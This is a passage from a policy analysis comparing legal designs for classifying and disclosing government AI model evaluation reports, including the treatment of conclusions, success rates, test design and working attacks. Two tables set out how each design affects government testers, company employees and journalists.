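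The line between insiders and outsiders is also less clear at AI companies. An engineer cleared for the government's test of a model is still an outsider to other government secrets. An embedded evaluator may know more about the model than any official but have no clearance. A statute would have to limit the stricter duty to information a person received under the clearance, so that the duty did not apply to their ordinary work.

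### How the designs compare

The first table shows how each design would treat the example report if an official had marked all of it Secret and nobody could fix the weakness. "Harm test" means that disclosure is lawful unless it causes, or probably will cause, the stated damage.

| Design | A. Conclusion | B. Success rates | C. Test design | D. Working attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short list | Harm test | Harm test | Harm test | Secret |
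| Rebuttable marking | Secret unless rebutted | Secret unless rebutted | Secret unless rebutted | Secret |
| Split report | Public | Usually public | Outline public | Secret |
| Fixed 90-day limit | Public, but late | Public, but late | Public, but late | Public with no fix |
| Appeals panel | Secret until the panel rules | Secret until the panel rules | Secret until the panel rules | Probably stays secret |
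| Stricter rules for insiders | Secret for insiders; harm test for outsiders | As for A | As for A | Secret for insiders; harm test for outsiders |

The second table shows the position of three people who might want to disclose some of it.

| Design | Government tester | Company employee | Journalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short list | Knows that the attack is off limits | Bound if the statute covers private findings | Bound by the same list |
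| Rebuttable marking | Has the evidence, but risks prison | Unaffected if the company's own copy is unmarked | Has to argue without the full file |
| Split report | Can repeat the public part | Needs the company to write one | Gets a conclusion, but can't check it |
| Fixed 90-day limit | Knows when the duty ends | Needs the deadline in the contract | Can get the full report after 90 days |
| Appeals panel | Can challenge the marking | Has no appeal over company secrets | Can request a review, then wait |
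| Stricter rules for insiders | Faces the strict rule | Depends on clearance and how the finding arrived | Faces the harm test |

The rebuttable marking works badly for layer A because a person with a warning must risk a trial to give it. The appeals panel and the 90-day limit also fail there if the warning is urgent, and strict rules for insiders stop the people most likely to have a warning from speaking. For layer D, the clearest failure is a fixed deadline that leads to publication even when no fix exists. A test of actual harm for outsiders also fails there.

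Split reports and appeals panels depend most on a trusted decision-maker. A split report can fail if an official writes a misleading summary, and an appeals panel that always believes the agency only adds delay. The rebuttable marking works only if the judge is willing to doubt officials. A short list requires less trust in individual cases because the legislature decides its contents in public, but someone still has to keep it current. Company employees gain little from any of the six rules unless a statute or their contract extends it to private findings.

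### Clarity and accuracy

A mixed rule may lose the clarity of a classification marking without gaining the accuracy of a harm test. A tester who has to consider a list, a presumption and a deadline could find it harder to follow than a rule based on classification or harm alone. Officials who classify too much information would presumably continue to do so.

This criticism is largely right about the rebuttable marking, because the tester can't know in advance whether a jury will accept the rebuttal, and the court still has to hear evidence about damage. It is weaker against a split report, because the tester knows from the approved public summary exactly which sentences are safe to repeat. A short list of working attacks would also be fairly clear for layers A and D, and most of the remaining doubt would be about the scores and test design.

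On accuracy, American practice shows that officials can at least apply a category and a harm test together. To keep most records secret after 25 years, an agency needs both an ISCAP-approved exemption and a judgement that release would damage national security. In September 2026 the State Department (2026) released parts of four records under freedom of information law. It marked the exemptions on each and told the requester that, where applicable, it had "considered the foreseeable harm standard". The requester can't tell from that sentence how carefully anyone considered it. ISCAP's reversals are better evidence that a second review changes results, but they involved old records and took years.

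None of these precedents is a test of a combined criminal offence or provides a measure of whether split reports reduce leaks. They suggest that the strength of the criticism depends on how lawmakers combine classification and harm. If both tests apply to the same page, its holder has to work out how it is marked, what harm disclosure could cause and which test takes priority. The holder usually has to apply only one test to each page if the statute puts working attacks in a fixed category and applies a harm test to conclusions.
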